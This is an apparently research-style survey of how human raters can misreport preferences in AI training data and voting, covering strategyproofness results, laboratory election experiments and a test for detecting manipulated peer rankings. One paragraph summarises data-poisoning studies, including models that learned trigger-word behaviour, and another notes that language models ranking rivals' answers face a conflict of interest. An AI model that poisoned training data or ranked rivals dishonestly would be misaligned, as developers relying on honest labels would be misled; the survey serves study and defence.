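Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a way to detect disagreement that a single score hides. Their reward models estimate a range of scores for each output, and the range is wide where raters' choices conflict. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A developer could use this measure to find outputs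 worth checking, but it can't distinguish a lie from an honest difference of opinion, since both widen the range.

### Changing the result by adding outputs

A win rate depends on which other outputs are in the data, so someone who can add outputs can change the result without any false votes. Suppose ten raters compare A with B, and six prefer B. Someone then adds C, a slightly worse version of A. The four raters who prefer A rank the outputs A, C, B, and the other six rank them B, A, C. A now leads with 14 wins to B's 12 and C's 4, although every rater was honest and most still prefer B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) calls this tactic "strategic nomination".

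Most raters can't add outputs, but some partly control what they compare. Procaccia and colleagues note that crowdworkers wrote the questions for Anthropic's training data. Near-copies can also appear by accident, because language models often give similar answers to the same question.

Their remedy gives less weight to outputs that resemble others. An output's weight is the share of all possible outputs that are closer to it than to any other output in the data, so two near-copies split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. They proved that adding a close enough copy then barely changes the fitted scores, which isn't true of the standard fit.

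They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with the standard fit, but the scores stayed about the same with the weighted fit. The test used one prompt and simulated raters, so it doesn't show how often copies distort real training data.

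The guarantee also assumes that raters value near-copies almost equally and so choose between them almost at random. In the example with ten raters, suppose A and C each have a weight of 1/4, B has a weight of 1/2, and each output counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself. If raters choose between A and C at random, B stays ahead of A, with weighted win rates of 0.55 and 0.45. If all ten can tell that C is worse than A, A's rate rises to 0.575 and A still overtakes B.

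The weighted fit offers little protection against false votes. A rater can't change the weights, which depend only on the outputs, but the fit still orders outputs by their weighted win rates, so a rater can still push a rival output down by ranking it dishonestly low.

### Exaggerating a preference

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters whose preferences differ in strength as well as direction. In their setup, each of k raters receives a fixed set of n comparisons. Every output has d features, such as length or caution, and each rater gives each feature a weight. To find an output's value to a rater, multiply each feature by the rater's weight for it and add the results. The developer knows the features but must estimate the weights from the raters' choices, and wants the trained model to have the highest average value across raters, called the model's welfare.

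Here, strategyproof means that no rater can expect to improve the trained model, as judged by their true weights, by choosing according to false ones. A looser version, ε-strategyproofness, allows a gain of at most ε.

Two existing methods for raters with different preferences fail this test. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights and picks the model with the highest total value, allowing for errors in the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, two outputs, and enough data for the estimates to be exact. The first feature could be thoroughness and the second caution.

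| | Output a: features (1/2, 1/2) | Output b: features (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Total with honest reports** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total with rater 1's false report** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

Honest reports lead to output a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike caution, the method picks b instead. Rater 1's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

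The method infers these weights from rater 1's pattern of choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, rater 1 would choose b over a about 56% of the time if honest, and 68% of the time to convey the false weights.

A rater can gain by lying under this method even when there are only two outputs, unlike in a majority vote, because the method adds up strengths of preference. Rater 1 ranks b above a in both the honest and the false report, and lies only by exaggerating how much worse a is.

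The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is meant to maximize the value received by the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2's true weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead, so that rater 2 values a at 1/2 and b at 3/8. Honest reports lead to a, which gives both raters 1/2. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1. The lowest value is now 0 for a and 3/8 for b, so the method picks b. Rater 1 gains by falsely appearing to be the worst-off rater under a.

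#### How much damage can one rater do?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest rater destroys almost all the welfare. In a version with ten raters, nine care only about the first of three features, with a weight of 1. Rater 1 cares only about the second, and nobody cares about the third. Output a has almost 1 unit of the first feature and nothing else. Output b has 0.01 of the second and almost 1 of the third.

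When every rater reports honestly, a wins with a total value of about 9. Suppose rater 1 instead claims a weight of 9 on the third feature and none on the others. This false weight slightly outweighs the nine honest raters together, so b wins, although its true total value is 0.01, all of it to rater 1.

The attack works because a rater can claim preferences nine times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could stop it by scaling every rater's weights to the same length. But scaling wouldn't prevent the manipulation in the example with thoroughness and caution. It shrinks the false weights (1, −1) to about (0.71, −0.71), and b still beats a by 0.53 to 0.50.

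### When the trained model samples its answers

In the settings discussed so far, training ends with the single highest-scoring output. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that chooses between two options at random, with odds that depend on their scores. They still assume that a rater's values are weighted sums of known features.

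Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Suppose the training questions match the ones the model will face in use, and each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every question. The trained model then gives every rater the same expected value as a lottery that, for each question, draws a rater at random and copies one of that rater's choices.

Under these conditions, a rater can gain by hiding doubt but never by reversing a preference, as burying requires. For example, with ten raters who have equal shares and a single question, a rater who would honestly choose x over y 60% of the time can raise the model's chance of choosing x by four percentage points by choosing x every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that more exaggeration always helps the rater. Once raters always choose the option they prefer, they can't exaggerate any further, and the method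 becomes strategyproof.

This and the Borda result can both hold, despite seeming to conflict, because the two analyses differ in how training uses the scores. If training picks the highest-scoring output, a small change in win rates can replace one winner with another, so a rater can gain by lying about a third output. If the model samples, each label only makes an option slightly more or less likely, and reversing a label shifts the odds against the rater's preference. Developers usually optimise hard for high scores but also penalise large departures from the original model, so real training is somewhere between the two. The theorem also covers choices between two answers, whereas a language model chooses among a vast number.

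### What it costs to remove the incentive

A developer who insists on a strategyproof method may have to accept a much worse model. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, every such method has cases in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however many labels the developer collects.

The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt. Each candidate becomes an output with its own feature, so a rater's weights can express any ranking. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance, such a rule must follow one fixed rater, choose between two fixed outputs, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

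Each of these does badly for some group of raters:

- **Following rater 1:** Rater 1 likes a best and b almost as much, while everyone else likes b best and a least. The method picks a, with a total value of 1, when b is worth almost k.
- **Choosing between two fixed outputs:** Every rater's top two choices are other outputs, so both of the fixed ones are worth almost nothing.
- **Following a randomly drawn rater:** Every rater has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice. The method picks somebody's favourite, worth about 1 in total, when the shared second choice is worth almost k.

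Suppose each of k raters values their favourite output at 1 and no output below 0. Drawing a rater at random and choosing their favourite gives an expected total value of at least 1. No output can have a total value above k, so this lottery achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total in expectation. A developer who wants a full guarantee of honesty can't improve on it in the worst case.

The lottery may do much better in typical cases. If all raters share a favourite, the lottery picks it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the lottery with the best possible model on four sets of human choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The lottery lost only a limited share of the welfare, and it lost less where raters agreed more. In theory, it loses the most when a few people very strongly prefer one option and a large majority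 weakly prefers the opposite. The researchers did not find that pattern in their data.

### The Pessimistic Median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the 1/k limit by making an extra assumption about what training can achieve. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most likely. It has four steps:

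1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the rater was using. More labels make the region smaller.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Judge each possible model by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model that does best.

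The extra assumption is that training can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Training then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. Suppose five raters have weights of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 4 for length. The median is −1, so the model gives short answers. The rater with a weight of 4 can't change this by exaggerating, because the median is still −1 even if they claim a weight of 400.

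If the method knew exactly which weights each rater was reporting, it would be completely strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them. A rater who slightly favours long answers may appear to dislike them, and can reduce that risk by exaggerating. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from any lie is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The number κ is large when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the models that training could produce. Raters can't influence κ, because the developer chooses the comparisons. Giving each rater four times as many similar comparisons roughly halves the bound. The remaining incentive to exaggerate doesn't weaken the welfare guarantee, since a rater who exaggerates in the right direction makes it clearer which way they lean.

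#### How much welfare does the median lose?

The upper bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of raters. The second comes from estimation error and scales as k/√n, where n is the number of labels from each rater. This second part also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover the best model. Adding raters shrinks the first part but increases the second unless each rater also labels more. Halving both parts takes about four times as many raters and 64 times as many labels from each. Because this is an upper bound, a real project might need far fewer raters and labels.

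The first part also relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching the average as the number of raters grows. This happens if the weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a lopsided case in which a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families, but a minority need the information badly. If nine users in ten give this information a weight of −1 and the tenth gives it 20, the average is 1.1 and the median is −1. Adding more users in the same proportions doesn't close that gap. Using the median stops the minority from changing the result by exaggerating, but it also means that the strength of their real need has no effect.

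#### What if training can't adjust features separately?

The method can fail when the model cannot vary each feature independently. For example, the model might have to produce one of the two earlier outputs, a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or b, with (3/4, 0). Three raters have weights of (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The medians are (1, 1), so a wins by 1 to 3/4. If the first rater reports (3, 0), the medians become (1, 0), and b wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first rater truly values b at 2.25 and a at 2, and so gains by misreporting. Real outputs often involve such trade-offs. A more thorough answer, for instance, is usually longer.

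The method also needs a known list of features that fully explains what raters value, and enough labels from each identifiable person to estimate the weight they give each feature. A project like InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors, could collect enough labels from each person, unlike a public website where visitors vote a few times and leave.

### Other approaches from 2025 and 2026

A median is less attractive when raters differ in accuracy rather than taste. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that repeatedly asks workers how likely one answer is to be better than another. If three workers say 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the median is 0.6, even if the first worker has always been right. The platform's average error therefore never disappears, no matter how many rounds it runs. A common alternative, Hedge, gives more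 weight to workers whose past answers had smaller errors, but workers with strong opinions can then gain weight by exaggerating.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method with a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. The method aims to represent groups of raters in proportion to their size, and assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives that group's favourite output. In equilibrium, where no group can gain by changing only its own report, every group names its true favourite, and there is a limit on how much groups can gain from other misreports.

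Honest reporting can also be optimal without any special safeguard. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select the outputs that a model learns from. Neither party can improve its own long-run result by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports. This theorem covers two parties with a particular selection process, so it doesn't contradict the results for panels of raters.

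Most of this work uses pairwise labels, but the 1/k limit applies to full rankings too. Its proof starts from an election in which voters rank every option, so asking for more detailed reports can't remove the conflict. The Pessimistic Median could probably work with full rankings, because its median step needs only each rater's estimated weights, which a developer could get from the Plackett–Luce model. The existing bounds don't cover this case directly. Splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them as separate choices would make the estimates look more certain than they are, since pairs from the same ranking aren't independent.

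### Training on deliberately false labels

Experiments on data poisoning give some idea of how sensitive real training is to false reports. Researchers alter part of a preference dataset, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on the original data. *SAFER* (2025) summarises several studies in which changing a small share of the labels biased a reward model or made it much less accurate. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews similar findings, including that some models learned to behave differently when a particular word appeared in the prompt.

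A single annotator can supply a larger share of the data than some of these experiments altered. If 40 contractors divide the work equally, each provides 2.5% of the labels. But a rater can falsify only their own labels, whereas a poisoner can often search the whole dataset for the most damaging ones to change. The experiments also don't show whether a rater with ordinary preferences would find it worthwhile to submit false labels.

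## How often people misreport in laboratory elections

In laboratory elections, experimenters can tell whether a ranking is honest because they pay each subject according to which option wins. A subject who will earn 14 tokens if A wins, 9 if B wins, 3 if C wins and nothing if D wins should prefer the options in that order. The experimenters can then compare that order with the ranking the subject submits.

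Measuring honesty against payoffs works only if subjects care mainly about their own earnings. To check this, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, asked 180 subjects for their rankings again under a random-ballot rule, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Between 11% and 13% of subjects at least once ranked an equal split above the option that paid them most, and 10% to 17% did the same for an option that paid the group more in total. Using these rankings instead of the payoffs to measure honesty made little difference to the overall results.

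### Kube and Puppe's committees of three

Kube and Puppe (2008) ran the experiment closest to a small panel ranking model outputs, in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* They put 144 people, almost all undergraduates, into committees of three. The members ranked four options under the Borda count, and their payoffs gave them the same preferences as the three raters in the earlier Borda example. Honest rankings would make B win, but one member could make A win by ranking B last. That member knew the other two's preferences, but the other two knew only their own payoffs.

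In half of the sessions, all three members voted at once, so the informed member had to guess how the others would vote. In the other half, the informed member voted last, after seeing the other two ballots. Each subject played three rounds, one in each role, and saw no results until the end. A successful lie earned five extra tokens, worth €1.50, but a failed one could cost six or more.

| What the informed member knew | Honest rankings | Lies aimed at a better result | Denominator for the lies |
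|---|---|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 24% | 11.1% and 16.7% | All 36 decisions in each version |
| The others' preferences and actual votes | 39% | 50% and 52.4% | Decisions in which a lie could get a better result |

The pairs of figures come from two sets of payoffs. In one, A gave all three members the same amount, and in the other, B did. If a sense of fairness had discouraged subjects from lying, they would have lied less when B was the equal option. They didn't, and the small differences within each pair were not statistically significant.

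The two rows use different denominators. When the informed member had not seen the votes, Kube and Puppe counted every decision as an opportunity, because a lie would have worked if the other two were honest. When the informed member had seen the votes, they counted only the cases in which some false ranking would have beaten the honest one. The published figures imply 47 such cases in 72 decisions, and subjects took advantage of 24 of them. As a share of all decisions, these lies rose from 14% to 33% when subjects could see the votes. That is still a large increase, but it is smaller than the difference between the two rows.

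Many informed members who could not see the votes misreported more cautiously. In 47% of their decisions, they put B, their second choice, first. Ranking B last would leave A only one point ahead if the others were honest, so a mistake by either of them could make C win. Ranking B first would give it a three-point lead. One subject explained, "I wanted to avoid receiving only my third- or fourth-highest alternative." This is still a strategic misreport, although it protects the result that honest voting would probably have produced.

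When both kinds of lie are counted, about three-quarters of the informed members who could not see the votes submitted a false ranking. Showing informed members the votes made successful manipulation more common but did not significantly change how many were honest.

#### False rankings without any information

The uninformed members also submitted some false rankings, although they couldn't tell which lie would help them. About 75% were honest in the first round, excluding votes that subjects described as random. Across all rounds, with those votes included, 63% were honest. Perhaps the members who lied suspected that someone else was better informed and wanted to spoil that person's plan.

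To test this, Kube and Puppe recruited another 96 people for a single vote in which everyone knew that nobody had any information about the others. Subjects in the two roles that had always been uninformed were honest 73% of the time, about the same as before, so suspicion was not the cause. Several questionnaire answers suggested a simpler reason, which is that people who have made the effort to come to a laboratory may find it hard just to report their preferences.

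When subjects in the previously informed role were not told the others' preferences, 26 of 32 (81%) were honest, compared with 31% of informed members in the main experiment. Learning the others' preferences therefore made subjects much less likely to be honest. But about a quarter of rankings were false even when subjects had nothing to base a strategy on, so a researcher who treats every false ranking as strategic will overestimate how common strategic misreporting is.

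### More practice, other rules and larger groups

Kube and Puppe's subjects had little chance to learn, but Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, gave 336 subjects much more practice. Groups of seven voted in 24 elections under plurality, approval or Borda, and saw the result after each one. Each group contained three factions with different favourites, and everyone's second choice was D. In half of the groups, members knew everyone's preferences, and in the rest, each member knew only their own.

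Under Borda, 42.0% of ballots were honest when subjects knew one another's preferences and 46.5% when they did not. On another 22% to 24% of ballots, subjects kept their favourite first but raised their least preferred option from last place, usually to bury a rival. On a further 19% to 25%, they moved their favourite down to second, nearly always to put D first. Of the 112 subjects who used Borda, 60 buried D in some elections and promoted it in others. Only six were honest in more than 20 of their 24 elections.

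Because of these lies, D won only 72% to 73% of the elections. It would have won all of them if every subject had submitted an honest Borda ballot. The lies partly cancelled out, since some subjects ranked D lower than they honestly would have and others ranked it higher.

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the same three rules and also found that subjects departed furthest from honesty under Borda, though their false ballots generally weren't the ones that would have served them best. Subjects voted both most honestly and most effectively under plurality, which is possible because an honest vote can be the best one available. Approval came in between on both measures.

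In Granic's experiment, by contrast, 87.3% of approval ballots were honest when preferences were known and 96.1% when they were not, partly because honesty is easier under approval. An approval ballot counts as honest if, for every option the voter approves, they also approve every option they like more. With four options, four of the 15 possible approval ballots pass this test, compared with one of the 24 possible Borda rankings. Subjects could respond to the state of the race by approving more or fewer options and still vote honestly. Comparing honesty rates across rules is therefore a poor way to judge how strategically people behave.

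#### Giving up a favourite under plurality

In *Information and strategic voting*, Tyszler and Schram (2015) varied how much voters would lose by getting their second choice instead of their favourite. Groups of 12 chose among three options by plurality vote. Each subject's first choice was worth 10 points, the second either 8 or 3, and the last 1. Subjects voted for their second choice more often when it was worth 8.

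This happened even when subjects knew nothing about the others' preferences, although an honest vote is then best if everyone else votes honestly. Tyszler and Schram attribute this to people making more mistakes when they lose little by them, as when they choose an option worth 8 instead of 10.

When subjects did know the others' preferences, they tended to support the leading option. Voters whose second choice was leading could use the compromising tactic described earlier to keep their last choice from winning, much as Kube and Puppe's cautious subjects did by putting B first.

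#### Rules that are hard to exploit

Subjects seem to vote strategically when they can work out how. *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 734 people in France and Canada. Groups of 21 or 63 chose among five options placed along a line from 0 to 20. Each subject also had a position on the line and, in one election drawn at random, earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. Everyone knew how the group's positions were distributed and saw the scores after each election.

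Under plurality and approval, a model of fully strategic voting predicted individual votes very well. Over four successive plurality elections, votes became concentrated on two of the five options. The model predicted votes poorly in two-round elections, where subjects relied on simpler rules of thumb. Under instant runoff (also called Hare), Blais and colleagues concluded that subjects voted honestly.

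A newer experiment casts doubt on that last conclusion. In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) had each subject vote alongside three computerised voters whose ballots the subject could see in advance. There were three or four options, and subjects had to pass a test on the rules before voting. Subjects found the best ballot less often under Hare than under Borda, but few of their Hare ballots were honest. Many subjects instead swapped their first and second choices, which happened more often under Hare than under Borda. Dellis and Kröger point out that subjects in the five-option experiment also reversed one pair on average under Hare.

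Making a rule hard to exploit may therefore make misreporting less successful without making it less common. Subjects in this experiment earned less under Hare than under Borda, and would have earned more under Hare if they had submitted the same ballots they used under Borda. A developer who wants accurate rankings for training data gains little if raters still misreport without benefiting.

#### Does a larger group make people more honest?

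Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,820 people in groups of 6, 30 or 1,200. Subjects chose among four or five options, saw everyone's payoffs on screen and received no results between votes. Many ballots were false under both plurality and Borda, while approval ballots were mostly honest.

Subjects voted honestly less often in the groups of 1,200 than in the laboratory groups of six, although a single vote among 1,200 almost never decides the result. Strategy is therefore unlikely to explain all the false ballots. The large groups voted online, where subjects may pay less attention, and some subjects may have voted for a fair result instead of their own best payoff.

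False Borda ballots did not always harm the outcome. In the simplest version with groups of six, each subject's second choice was an equal split. The equal split would always have won if subjects had filled in their Borda ballots honestly, and it won 96.7% of the time with the ballots they cast, compared with 38.9% under plurality.

### Is the fear of manipulation exaggerated?

Even with full information about the other votes, only about half of Kube and Puppe's subjects misreported when doing so could get them a better result. Kube and Puppe called this rate an upper bound and expected less manipulation in real settings, which are more complex and involve inexperienced people.

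*Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives further evidence that people miss opportunities. It analyses elections in which groups of four chose a leader for a task that determined the group's pay. In about 70% of these elections, at least one member could have gained by acting differently, judging by the members' reported preferences.

But half is not a convincing upper bound. It counts only lies aimed at a better result, and cautious lies were more than three times as common when subjects couldn't see the votes. It also comes from people who played three rounds without feedback. Dellis and Kröger's subjects got better at finding the best Borda ballot with experience. In Granic's plurality elections, the two factions that needed to cooperate to defeat the third voted honestly 43.8% of the time in the first two elections of each series of eight, but only 16.3% of the time in the last two. When they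 didn't know the others' preferences, their rate of honest voting fell from 88.5% to 59.9%. A person who rates outputs every day could learn much more than a subject who votes three times.

In Granic's experiment, more than half of the Borda ballots were false, even though the difference between a subject's first and second choices was worth only about 12 euro cents per election. This weakens the objection that laboratory stakes are small. Still, the stakes in these experiments were far below the commercial value of a high leaderboard place, and the results don't show how people would behave with that much to gain. Larger stakes might even discourage some lies, because people would also lose more when a lie failed. Kube and Puppe's subjects could gain five tokens but lose six, and many of them chose the safe option.

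The lack of coordination is more serious. Blais and colleagues banned communication, and the other experiments gave subjects no way to agree on a plan, though Granic's plurality groups coordinated to some extent by watching past results. People who can talk could divide up the necessary lies and reassure one another that nobody will vote unpredictably, which would remove much of the risk that made Kube and Puppe's subjects cautious. In Green-Armytage's simulations, too, a coordinated group could change the outcome of many elections.

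The reassuring conclusion is therefore reasonable for inexperienced raters who act alone and know little about the other votes, but not for organised groups or experienced raters who regularly see results.

### What raters of AI outputs can know

A paid annotator usually sees the outputs and some instructions, but not the other annotators' reports or the counting rule. The closest laboratory case is Kube and Puppe's follow-up, in which nobody knew the others' preferences and 73% to 81% of rankings were honest. But those subjects knew they were voting under Borda, whereas an annotator who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether burying a rival will help.

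Even without seeing the other reports, a rater who reads four answers can often guess which one most people will like. That rater is in much the same position as an informed member who couldn't see the votes. If the rater also cares about the result, the experiment suggests that backing the likely winner will be a more common lie than burying it. Such lies would make raters appear to agree more than they do and conceal minority views. A developer who looks only for unusual rankings would miss these lies.

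The pace and wording of a task can also affect reports. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *Voting under time pressure*, found that subjects with little time voted more honestly under plurality, while approval votes did not change. An annotator working quickly may have no time to plan a lie, although haste can cause ordinary mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025), in *The framing of elections*, described the same plurality election to some subjects as a "competition" and to others as "cooperation". The word "competition" led some voters to switch to the option that paid them most. Instructions that present a comparison as a contest between models might likewise change reports without changing incentives.

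### Hiding other raters' reports

A developer can keep reports sealed until everyone has finished. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, lies aimed at a better result fell from 33% of all decisions when people voted last to 14% when everyone voted at the same time, but rankings were no more honest overall. Sealing reports makes manipulation riskier and less effective, which matters most when a single ranking can decide the winner.

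Hiding only the current reports may not be enough to prevent misreporting. Subjects in Granic's Borda elections were almost as dishonest when they knew nothing about the others' preferences as when they knew everything, probably in part because they saw the result of every election. If the same outputs or models compete repeatedly, a rater can learn from past results which rival to bury. Sealing reports should therefore work better for a panel that judges new outputs each time than for a leaderboard that ranks the same models for months.

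Sharing provisional rankings before the final vote carries a similar risk, because raters can exploit the information and the provisional rankings may not be honest either. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Way Elections*, subjects generally did not vote the way they had answered a pre-election poll.

Under some voting rules, a compromise candidate wins less often when voters don't know one another's preferences. In Granic's plurality elections, D won 54% of the time when subjects knew one another's preferences and only 9% when they did not. D was nobody's favourite, so it could win only if subjects gave up their favourites, and to do that they had to know that D was a good compromise. Under Borda, D won about equally often in both cases, because subjects' rankings already reflected its broad support. A developer who collects full rankings can therefore hide raters'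 preferences from one another with little effect on whether a good compromise wins. If each rater picks only the best output, hiding those preferences may prevent the compromise from winning.

Public leaderboards can't hide their totals permanently, since publishing them is the purpose of the site. They could publish scores less often, so that voters don't know exactly how close two models are. But voters could still identify the main rivals from old scores, and Holliday and colleagues' networks could exploit the Borda count with only partial information.

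## Raters whose own work is being ranked

Raters who have entered the contest they are judging have a motive to misreport, since ranking a rival low may move their own entry up. Employees face this conflict when they grade colleagues who want the same promotion, and so do researchers who review grant proposals that compete with their own. Language models that rank each other's answers are in a similar position. Subjects in laboratory elections, by contrast, have a motive to misreport only because the experimenters pay them according to who wins.

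### The Art Exhibition Game

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied 144 people who judged one another's drawings. In each round, participants drew an image on a computer and submitted it to one of several exhibitions. They then scored three images by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Images with high scores went on display. In one version of the game, every displayed image earned its author a fixed amount of money. In the competitive version, the successful authors shared the reward, so each rival's success cost the others money.

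Reviewers competed directly with authors who had chosen the same exhibition. *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that a number of reviewers deliberately marked down these rivals. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports that reviewers also agreed less with one another under competition, and that the rejection rate rose by 20%.

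Higher standards could also have raised the rejection rate. To check, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 evaluations of the images from 620 outside raters who had nothing to gain from the result. By these ratings, competition did not improve the average quality of the displayed images, because reviewers rejected more good work as well as more bad work. But competition did lead participants to draw more varied and innovative images.

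People also misreport in real contests. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) reviews field studies in which employees lowered the grades of coworkers competing with them for promotion, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured their friends and family.

### Why rankings are harder to exploit than scores

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that if each entry's place depends on its average score, a reviewer who cares only about their own place should give every rival the lowest possible mark. The reviewer doesn't need to know how good their own entry is, because a low mark never helps a rival.

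Moving one rival down a ranking moves another up. Stelmakh and colleagues examined a contest with five reviewers who each have one entry. Each reviewer ranks three entries assigned at random, and a Borda count orders all five. Four reviewers rank honestly, and the researchers compared honesty by the fifth with every fixed rearrangement of the honest order, such as always reversing it. No rearrangement beat honesty at every possible position of the fifth reviewer's own entry.

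For example, suppose there are five entries, A to E, from best to worst. A's author ranks C, D and E; B's author ranks A, C and D; C's and D's authors each rank A, B and E; and E's author ranks B, C and D. First, second and third place on each ballot earn 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Entry | Points if all are honest | Points if B's author reverses their ranking | Points if D's author reverses their ranking |
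|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 |

B moves from a tie for second place to a three-way tie for first if its author reverses their ranking. If D's author does the same, D falls from fourth place to last, because the two points taken from A go to E, the only entry that D was beating. With scores instead of rankings, D's author could have given A, B and E zero each without raising any of them.

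A rater who wants to exploit a ranking has to guess where their own entry stands, which makes rankings the safer format when raters compete. But false rankings are harder to spot than false scores. A reviewer who gives only low scores stands out, and Balietti and colleagues detected manipulation by comparing the scores people gave with honest ones. Some reviewers may avoid detection by raising the scores of weak entries while lowering those of strong ones. In a ranking, every reviewer uses each place exactly once, so the overall distribution is the same whether or not the reviewer is honest.

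### How people manipulate a ranking

Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University play a game to find out which false rankings people choose. Each game had 20 players, whose entries had different values from 1 to 20. Each student learned the value of their own entry and of four others, then ranked those four. A Borda count combined all 20 players' rankings.

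The researchers told subjects to manipulate their rankings to improve their own place. In the first four of five rounds, the other players were computer programs that ranked honestly, and subjects learned after each round whether their ranking had been better on average than a random one. In the fifth round, they played against one another.

The game shows how people manipulate a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often they choose to. The researchers gave the instruction because they expected many students to stay honest in real grading, where cheating is unethical. All but two subjects manipulated in all five rounds, and the other two did so in four.

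The researchers identified six strategies from the subjects' rankings and written explanations. The table shows how a player with a value of 10 would rank players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 under each strategy. The percentages leave out subjects whose strategy the researchers could not classify.

| Strategy | Method | Ranking submitted | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
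| Reverse | Lowest value first | 2, 7, 12, 16 | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Distance | Value furthest from one's own first | 2, 16, 7, 12 | 37% | 93% | 78% |
| See-Saw | Reverse if one's own value is above 10, otherwise honest | 16, 12, 7, 2 | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Better-to-Bottom | Weaker players first, then stronger ones | 2, 7, 16, 12 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Worse-to-Bottom | Stronger players first, then weaker ones | 12, 16, 7, 2 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
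| 2x-Distance | Distance, after changing each value v to the smaller of 20 − v and v − 1 | 2, 16, 7, 12 | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Half of the classified subjects began by reversing the honest order. Against honest opponents, reversal gains nothing on average across all positions, because it helps players with strong entries and hurts those with weak ones. Most subjects then moved to a strategy called Distance, which ranks the closest rivals last and gives the high places to players who are too far ahead to catch or too far behind to be a threat. Against honest opponents, Distance helps on average whatever the player's position.

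Subjects had some help in working this out. Distance's share rose from 53% in round 2 to 93% in round 3, after the researchers gave a hint about how the game worked. The game was also easier to exploit than most real contests, because subjects knew the exact value of their own entry and of the entries they ranked. Many seemed lost when they did not know how their opponents would behave. The researchers could not classify 18 of the 55 subjects in round 5, compared with four in round 4. The subjects who used 2x-Distance in round 5 had guessed that the others would use Distance, and chose 2x-Distance to counter it.

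### A statistical test for manipulation

A single odd ranking proves little, but if many reviewers submit rankings that happen to help their own entries, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Stelmakh and colleagues turned this idea into a test with three steps:

1. For each reviewer, find the place their own entry took. Subtract the average place it would have taken if the reviewer had put the same rivals in a random order and everyone else's ranking had stayed the same. Add up these differences over all reviewers. A negative total means that reviewers' rankings tended to help their own entries.
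2. Shuffle the authors, so that each reviewer counts as the author of some other entry that they did not review. Keep the rankings as they are and calculate the total again. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
3. Compare the real total with the shuffled ones. With 100 shuffles and a 5% limit on false alarms, the test reports manipulation if the real total is below the sixth-lowest shuffled total.

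If tied entries share the better place in the example with five entries, B finishes second on average over the six possible orders of A, C and D. B also finishes second when its author ranks honestly, so the difference is 0. The reversed ranking puts B joint first, a difference of −1.

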